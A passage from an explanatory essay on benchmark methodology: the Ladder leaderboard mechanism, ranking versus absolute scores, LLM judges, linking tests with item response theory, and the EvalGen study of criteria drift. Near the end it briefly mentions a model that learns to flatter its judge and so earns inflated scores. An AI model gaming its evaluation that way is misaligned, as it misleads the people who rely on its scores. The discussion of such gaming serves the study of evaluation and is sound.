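2. When the team submits an entry, the organiser calculates its error on the hidden answers.
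3. If this is lower than the recorded error by more than η, the organiser records it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the record stays the same.
4. The team sees only the recorded error.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the record is 0.30. A new entry with an error of 0.294 leaves the record at 0.30, so the team learns only that the improvement was too small to count. An entry with an error of 0.284 changes the record to 0.28. After the first entry, the record can change at most 100 times, however many entries the team submits. The proof relies on this limit because it keeps the number of possible sequences of replies relatively small, which restricts how much a team can learn about the hidden answers.

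With n hidden answers and k entries, the attack can inflate an ordinary leaderboard's scores by an amount that grows as √(k/n). The Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 hidden answers, going from 10 entries to 1,000 multiplies the first quantity by 10 and the second by only about 1.13.

The Ladder also worked on 1,785 real entries from a competition to predict the quality of photographs. It hid small improvements, but its rankings were still very close to the original ones. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting comes from the proof and simulated attacks. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that, for a given accuracy, the number of hidden answers needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

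Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why some tests stay reliable despite heavy reuse. If researchers look only at whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect following the same procedure, which could have protected ImageNet.

### What benchmarks can establish

Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, Quanta Magazine reports. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but absolute scores don't. To test this, researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that deliberately differs from ImageNet in almost everything except size. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

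The Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* similarly distinguishes benchmarks that show a direction from benchmarks that certify a level. Someone choosing between two models only needs to know how they rank, but whether a model meets a safety threshold depends on its level. If a rule had required 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the best model in the replication would have passed on the old images and failed on the new ones.

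Hardt thinks even rankings have become less reliable for language models. Developers train them on huge collections of web text, so a weaker model may rank above a stronger one because it saw more material like the test. One remedy is to give every model the same additional training for the task before testing it.

Averaging ranks across tasks causes another problem, because new entrants can reverse the order of two models whose own results haven't changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. If they are the only entrants, A has the better average rank, 1.33 compared with 1.67. Now add two weak models that lose to both on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, with an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads.

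Some evaluators use language models as judges because people can no longer reliably assess the strongest systems. Statistical methods can correct a judge's biases using some human-checked answers. But Hardt reports that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

### Scoring old and new systems under both criteria

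If a criterion has to change, testers can separate its effect from real progress by scoring both systems under both versions. Suppose the new version is harder:

| | Old criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60 | 40 |
| New system | 80 | 60 |

The developer published 60 for the old system and now publishes 60 for the new one, so there seems to have been no progress. The full table shows a gain of 20 under either criterion. The published change is the new system's gain under the new criterion plus the effect of the revision on the old system:

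60 − 60 = (60 − 40) + (40 − 60) = 20 − 20

An easier criterion can create the opposite illusion:

| | Old criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60 | 80 |
| New system | 60 | 80 |

Here the published score rises from 60 to 80, although the new system is no better under either criterion.

The old and new versions of a criterion may also show gains of different sizes. If the new system gains 20 points under the old version and 5 under the new one, no single number describes its progress. The new version may give more weight to skills that improved less, or the old one may reward something that developers learned to exploit. Publishing both gains at least lets readers see the difference.

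If only the grading has changed, testers can regrade saved answers. If the tasks or the harness have changed, they have to run the old system again, which costs money and may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

### Linking two tests through shared questions

When testers can't rerun an old system, they can include some of the old questions in the new test. Suppose the old system scored 60% on the old test and 50% on the questions both tests share. The new system scores 60% on the new test and 70% on the shared questions. The overall scores match, but the new system did better on the shared questions, so it is probably the better system and the new test is probably harder.

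Item response theory, which exam boards use for the same purpose, turns this into a common scale. In its simplest form, a system of ability θ solves a question of difficulty δ with probability

1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

Suppose the analysts set zero on each scale at the average difficulty of that test. If we ignore the spread of difficulties, a score of 60% puts each system at about 0.4 on its own scale. The shared questions have a difficulty of about 0.4 on the old scale, because the old system solves half of them, and about −0.45 on the new scale, because the new system solves 70%. Adding 0.85 to every value on the new scale gives the shared questions the same difficulty on both scales and puts the new system at 1.25 on the old scale.

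The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in 2025, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but those tested on several link the benchmarks to one another. A benchmark that is now too easy can therefore still help to place old models on the same scale as new ones.

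Truong and Koyejo complain in *AI Measurement Science* that leaderboards report scores without specifying their scale. Linking tests through shared questions provides such a scale, but its accuracy depends on those questions. If the results are independent, the difference between scores of 50% and 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with 20 shared questions and about 5 with 200. If the shared questions were in the new system's training data, its gain on them may reflect memorization, in which case the linked scale will overstate its progress everywhere.

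### The case against fixed tests

Developers can train models specifically for fixed questions, the answers can leak, and even a test without these problems eventually becomes too easy. Suppose a model answers 98% of 500 questions correctly and its successor makes half as many mistakes. The successor scores 99%, a difference of five questions, which could easily be due to chance.

A dynamic benchmark continually replaces its questions. People collect questions that defeat the current models, developers train on them, and the cycle repeats. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds.

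A deeper objection is that people may not know what they want from a system until they see what it produces. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's answers. The tool suggests criteria, the user edits them and marks sample answers as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that best match those marks.

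Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The supplied task was to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets, though participants could change it. Shankar and colleagues observed that grading answers changed the participants' criteria, and called this "criteria drift". Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but had to grade some answers before they could work out what their criteria were.

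Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answer. The same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. For example, two of them first required every item in an answer to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model failed to do this, they wanted to require only that most items were.

In the scalar model, this last change moves the target towards the learner. It may still have been sensible if the participants realised that an occasional common noun did no harm. Other changes removed ambiguities. For example, one participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to decide whether a rule against hashtags covered both. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

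A criterion that stays constant can also preserve an early mistake. One participant twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that it was bad.

The study is small and qualitative, and most participants kept a task that someone else had designed. People who had worked on a task for years might know better what they wanted. But the finding fits the blue-dot experiments of Levari and colleagues. Developers have since built similar discovery into training, as Rezaei and colleagues did by adding rubric criteria during the process.

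Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging a model's answers. If so, demanding a complete list in advance would produce a worse list, or one that people quietly ignore.

### Changing a criterion without losing the record

People can discover their criteria on one set of answers and apply them to another, much as researchers separate exploratory studies from confirmatory ones. With 100 answers, a team could proceed as follows:

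1. The team grades 30 answers and revises its criteria freely along the way.
2. It writes the criteria down as a dated version, with a reason for each change.
3. It regrades the 30 answers, because the early grades followed older criteria.
4. It grades the other 70, which nobody has looked at, without changing anything.
5. If those answers reveal a fault, the team records it for the next version and finishes grading with the current one.

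When the next version arrives, the team regrades the saved answers and also keeps reporting scores on the old scale. In the proper-noun example, readers would see how many answers passed when every item had to be a proper noun and how many when only most did. They could then judge whether the change was reasonable.

None of this stops gaming, because a model that has learned to flatter the judge may get an inflated score under both versions. The old scale also loses value once its answers become public or most systems approach full marks. Keeping some questions private delays this, and a procedure like the Ladder limits what developers can learn from scores, but neither helps if the answers leak in another way.

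Keeping several versions of a benchmark also gives developers more scores to choose from. If a model scores 71, 74 and 79 on three versions, its developer can advertise the 79 and mention the others in an appendix. To prevent this, the maintainers have to specify which version gives the main result before anyone runs the test.

A record of changes also does not determine who may make them or how far they may go. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, outsiders could compare the old and new texts line by line, but they could not keep the old one in force.
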